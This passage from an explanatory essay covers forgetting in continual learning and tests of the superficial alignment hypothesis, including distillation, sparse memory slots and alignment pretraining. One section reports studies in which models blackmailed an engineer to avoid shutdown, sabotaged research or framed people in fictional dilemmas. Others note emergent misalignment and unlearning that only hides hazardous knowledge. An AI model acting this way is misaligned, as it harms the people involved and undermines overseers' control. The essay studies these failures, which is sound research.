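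### Learning company documents and recovering what was lost

Another option is to accept some damage and repair it afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes training Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents. The trained model then answered ordinary chat prompts, and the original model, serving as the teacher, scored each token by how likely it would have been to write that token. The repair is a separate stage, whereas Kaplan and colleagues penalised changes while the model was learning.

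| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair used no company documents, yet the model's score on questions about them rose by five points. Some of the knowledge was probably already in the weights, but the model couldn't retrieve it, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The final model still got most of the document questions wrong, and these two tests don't measure whether it forgot other facts.

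No mixture of documents and chat fully preserved instruction following, even though the chat answers came from the original model. Thinking Machines Lab also fine-tuned a larger model only on its own answers, and it still got worse at following instructions. This is possibly because each small batch differs slightly by chance from the model's usual output, so the weights shift a little at every step and the changes add up. In distillation, a fixed teacher keeps pulling the model back. The company says this repair takes little computation but doesn't report how much. In a mathematics experiment, distillation needed 9 to 30 times less computation than further fine-tuning was estimated to need for the same score.

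### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues instead change the network so that facts share fewer weights. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced one feed-forward layer with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model uses only the 128 slots whose keys match it best. Training changes only the values.

Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or general knowledge. The researchers therefore rank the slots with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

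score = (share of this batch's accesses) × log[(*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1)]

*B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and *b* is how many of them used the slot. With natural logarithms, a slot with 2% of the accesses scores 0.092 if nine ordinary batches used it, and zero if all of them did. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each in a batch of paraphrases. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning, for the same amount of new learning. The methods used different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), but sparse updating also caused less forgetting when all of them used the same one. The main drawback is that the model needs a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026)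 added such layers to models that had already finished pretraining, and they also learned quickly and forgot little.

This supports French's diagnosis, since forgetting fell sharply when new facts shared fewer weights with old knowledge. The slots are more like a hippocampus inside the network than like the neocortex. However, the tests measured direct recall of the trained facts, so they don't show whether the model could combine facts stored in different slots.

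### What deployed systems do

Deployed models rely mainly on the fast store. In January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues described current AI systems as static after deployment. Retrieval and prompting can change their behaviour, but their weights don't change with experience. Developers do train models further as facts change and new fields of text appear, which *When to Review* described in August 2026 as increasingly common.

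Some developers now use distillation to build models before release. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teacher models over two rounds, in areas such as reasoning, code and mathematics. This combines skills from several models but doesn't move facts from users' documents or conversations into the weights. Keeping new facts outside the weights, the fast half of the theory's remedy, is in everyday use, while the evidence for moving them in gradually comes mostly from experiments.

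### Many rounds of transfer

A system that learned continually would have to repeat the transfer hundreds of times, but these experiments cover very few rounds. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills in sequence, and Lin and colleagues used one stream of 1,000 facts. Thinking Machines Lab suggested alternating between learning and repair but ran only one cycle. Early success may not last, since repeated ROME edits led to sudden collapse.

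Repeated updates could cause problems that don't appear after a single round. If each version of a model generates the training targets for the next, an error absorbed in one round becomes part of the targets in later ones. The amount of old text to replay also grows over time. If every monthly update replayed a tenth of the text from each earlier month, the hundredth update would include almost ten months' worth of old text. With a fixed replay budget, each earlier month's share would shrink with every update.

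Facts also change more than once. When Velmora elects a new mayor, a developer can replace the entry in the store, but updating the weights is harder because the model must remember Ida Kronholt as a former mayor and stop naming her as the current one. The developer must also decide when the weights hold a fact securely enough to delete it from the store. A good test would simulate several years of monthly updates, including facts that change repeatedly, and keep checking what the model remembers from every earlier month and from pretraining.

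## Whether alignment training only reshapes existing knowledge

Developers use much of late-stage training to change how a model behaves rather than to add facts. Alignment training is the part meant to make the model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and act as its developer intends. It usually combines fine-tuning on example conversations with reinforcement learning. Teaching a model a few thousand facts can badly damage it, yet alignment training produces useful assistants. One popular explanation is that alignment training adds almost nothing and only brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

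### A thousand examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues named in *LIMA* (2023), holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the model has already learned many styles from pretraining text such as forum arguments, manuals and novels, and alignment training only picks out the style of a helpful assistant.

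If alignment training only reshapes existing knowledge, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. The prompts covered many subjects, and the responses shared one style. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

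These ratings mostly reflect how helpful and well presented the answers are, so they can't show whether a model has learned new facts or can solve harder problems. LIMA also learned some behaviours better than others from its thousand examples. Only 13 of them dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

The hypothesis combines three claims: alignment training adds no facts, it adds no abilities, and it changes only surface behaviour such as tone and format. Each could be true without the others. A model might learn to solve a new kind of problem without learning any new fact. Training might also change a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when several responses are possible, without changing its facts or abilities.

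### Facts in alignment data

The claim about facts fairly describes ordinary alignment data. LIMA's training set had little room for new knowledge, since LLaMA's pretraining text was nearly two million times as long. Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only training also suggests that a model can learn an assistant's style without learning facts.

But this reflects what developers choose to put in the data, not a limit on what late-stage training can do. Synthetic documents can implant a fact late in training, and *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions.

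### Which words change

The most direct evidence that alignment training changes only the surface comes from comparing a model's word choices before and after it. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B Chat answer questions and checked, at each token, what the pretrained version would have written after the same text. The two models' first choices matched for about 78% of tokens, and the chat model's choice was among the pretrained model's top three for 92%. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as transitions and safety warnings. A fixed prompt with a few example conversations gave a pretrained model much of the same behaviour without further training.

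Counting the tokens on which the chat model and the pretrained model differ can understate how much training changed. Once the chat model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the pretrained model will also continue with a refusal, so the two agree on the rest of an answer that the pretrained model would not have started. In a 200-token solution to a maths problem, one changed digit is 0.5% of the tokens but can determine whether the answer is correct.

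*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests the claim more directly, by giving a pretrained model only the changes from alignment that affect its final choice of each token. These changes were enough to make the model safe and stop it producing toxic text, but it still did worse than the fully aligned model on school maths problems and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

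Refusals may be among the shallowest behaviors a model learns. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, and that later fine-tuning on harmless data easily undoes it.

### Abilities under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a given letter appears in a string, so that they would know exactly what each model could do before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models to do something different, such as counting another letter.

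The models behaved as if they had lost the original ability. But disabling a few neurons could bring it back, and brief retraining restored it much faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters the original ability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses it. Hetherington and Seidenberg's network had likewise relearned old sums faster than it learned new ones.

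Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found similar signs in larger language models. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Most of the "unlearning" methods they examined, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, appeared to hide it instead.

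This is good evidence that late-stage training often leaves old abilities in place, but weaker evidence that it can't create new ones, because a model could combine existing functions to do something it couldn't do before.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Reasoning is the hardest case for the hypothesis to explain. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned models on more and more examples. A handful of examples taught the models the right style, but accuracy on maths and multi-step questions kept improving with more data, roughly following a power law. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". A defender could reply that the models already had the ability and the extra examples only made it more reliable.

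Researchers have tried to settle this for reinforcement learning by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts. With 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 99.4% chance of solving each one. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but even with 256 attempts the model can now solve only the first problem.

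In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems given enough attempts. They concluded that the training mostly made the models favour lines of reasoning they could already produce. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers enabled models to solve new problems, so at least one late-stage method adds abilities.

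*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence to the contrary. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The earlier result may therefore partly reflect short training on narrow tasks.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces, so in one sense it always selects from what the model can already do. But it can still create an ability that is new for practical purposes. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right one time in ten. It will complete the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete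 the solution about 35% of the time. The original model could sometimes do each step, but sampling from it would almost never have produced the whole solution.

This training usually rewards correct answers in maths and code, so it isn't alignment in the narrow sense. But developers often run it in the same stage as alignment training, and the hypothesis is frequently applied to that whole stage.

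### Measuring alignment in kilobytes

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that these disputes persist because nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They replace both with the length of a computer program:

*C*(*T*, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task *T*

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model with weights θ

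The difference between the two numbers is the information the model holds about the task. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large and the second is small.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs and used their lengths as upper limits. The programs contained compressed training examples, a small set of added weights, or a prompt. LIMA's thousand examples and Lin and colleagues' fixed prompt can therefore be compared by program length.

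Researchers tested SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on school maths, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks. The pretrained models could perform well, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance. Post-training thus gave easy access to performance that pretraining had already made possible.

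The definition makes the hypothesis testable, but a short program doesn't have to be superficial. The sentence "The mayor of Velmora is Ida Kronholt." takes 37 bytes, so 151 kilobytes could hold about 4,000 such facts. The measure also ignores computation. The rules of chess fit in a short program, and another short program could learn to play well by playing against itself for a long time, so the length of the two programs would be a poor measure of how much the system had learned.

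### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning also seems to damage a model less than fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train language models on maths, science questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model.

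Most tasks have many acceptable answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens the ones a model already gives, while fine-tuning trains the model to give whichever ones are in the dataset. Suppose a model gives one acceptable answer, A, with probability 0.30 and another, B, with probability 0.01, and is otherwise wrong. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the others in proportion, the model will give A 97% of the time and B 3%. If the fine-tuning data contains only B, the model will learn to give B every time. The reverse divergence used in self-distillation can measure how much each method changes the model, with the new probabilities as *s* and the old ones as *t*. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.2 for reinforcement learning and 4.6 for fine-tuning, although both resulting models always answer correctly.

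Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the size of this change was what mattered by training a small image classifier to give any even label to an even digit and any odd label to an odd one. They calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs and fine-tuned it on those. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning also causes little forgetting if its targets are close to what the network already does.

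This helps explain why alignment training can change a model's behaviour without ruining its knowledge, but it offers little help with adding facts. The question "Who is the mayor of Velmora?" has only one right answer. If the model gives that answer with probability 0.001, making it certain requires a change of 6.9 nats, whatever the training method. Reinforcement learning would also need about a thousand attempts on average to produce the right answer once.

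### Teaching Claude reasons

Dispositions are harder to test than facts, because a model may behave well in the situations its developer thought of and badly in others. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this.

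Researchers think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, so when it had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of conversation and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

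| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of good behaviour alone, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, despite containing one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each advice response to fit its constitution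 (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents before any chat training. Some documents were about the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. Neither kind described situations like those in the test, but a large, well-constructed set cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

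Documents taught the constitution's content better than conversations with the same information. One suggested reason is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents, whereas a chat example in which the assistant states something unfamiliar may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This applies Schulman's explanation of guessing to facts about the model itself.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment changes only surface behaviour, since training on stories about other subjects changed what a model did in unfamiliar situations. But they support another part of the hypothesis, because a model can hardly learn ethics from nothing in three million tokens. The training probably drew on an understanding of people and their reasons that the model already had.

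The models also didn't fully adopt the new character. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a description of Claude without always applying it to itself, much as it can recite a fact without using it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a model's outputs whether training has changed its dispositions or only its responses to familiar tests.

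### Alignment data in pretraining

If models fall back on what they learned in pretraining, developers could try to improve that instead. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in what they read about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AIs that behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then measured how often each model chose the harmful action in two-option questions. The documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not the second, which came from textbooks:

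| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, covered questions | Harmful choice, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the covered questions, versus 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. The model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

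The documents also worked when added late. When they were added only in the last 1% of training before the chat stage, 15.2% of the finished model's choices were harmful, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were spread throughout pretraining. In the experiment with music, chemistry and proofs, by contrast, early mixing had a clear advantage. The kind of text may therefore matter more for dispositions than when the model sees it, though there was only one training run for each condition.

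Sam and colleagues tested more directly whether early alignment is harder to remove. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. From a point that varied between models, the training text included safety data, made up of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which is known to weaken safety training. With ordinary text generation, the models that then best resisted harmful requests were those that had received safety data from the start of pretraining or from a fifth of the way through. But models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

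In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about well-behaved AIs in one run and badly behaved AIs in another. They then trained both resulting models, and a third that had seen neither set of documents, to reason about maths, code and other questions.

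The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps between them were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly gave similar results, and both often gave better results than no documents. The researchers suggest that merely making alignment a more prominent subject may have helped. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

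The two companies' results may be compatible. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and its rewards were unrelated to character. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's explained a whole set of values while Tice and colleagues' mostly showed an AI choosing between two actions. Nobody has yet varied the documents and the rewards separately in the same model.

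### Do dispositions interfere as facts do?

The hypothesis is right that late-stage training can achieve a lot with little data when it builds on something the model already has, such as a style of answering, a step in a proof or an idea of what a decent character would do. The stronger claim, that late-stage training can only choose a format, fails for all three. Developers can add facts if they supply enough varied text, reinforcement learning can combine steps into solutions the model couldn't reach before, and training on reasons can change how a model acts in situations the training data didn't cover.

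McClelland's results with the trout and the penguin suggest why some training damages existing knowledge more than other training does. A story about a kind, honest AI may fit what the model already knows about kind, honest people, as the trout fitted what the small network knew about fish. But none of these studies tested that explanation. Nobody in the alignment experiments measured how much situations overlapped before training, as Kaplan and colleagues did for names, and then checked whether the overlap predicted which behaviours changed.

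Existing results don't clearly favour the analogy. Fine-tuning a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. This phenomenon, called emergent misalignment, resembles spillover. But training on narrow examples of good behaviour often has only narrow effects, and overlap between situations doesn't obviously explain why bad behaviour would spread further than good behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that their pretraining documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

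It is also unclear how many facts a model loses when its values change. Tice and colleagues' model with ordinary pretraining scored 53% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51% for the model trained on good examples throughout and 47% for the two trained on them only late. Interference would produce this pattern, but scores on PopQA, which tests less well-known facts, stayed at 10% or 11%, and single training runs can differ by chance. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of dilemma, then check how its behaviour changes in situations whose similarity to those dilemmas has been measured, and which facts about the people and places in the dilemmas it gets wrong.
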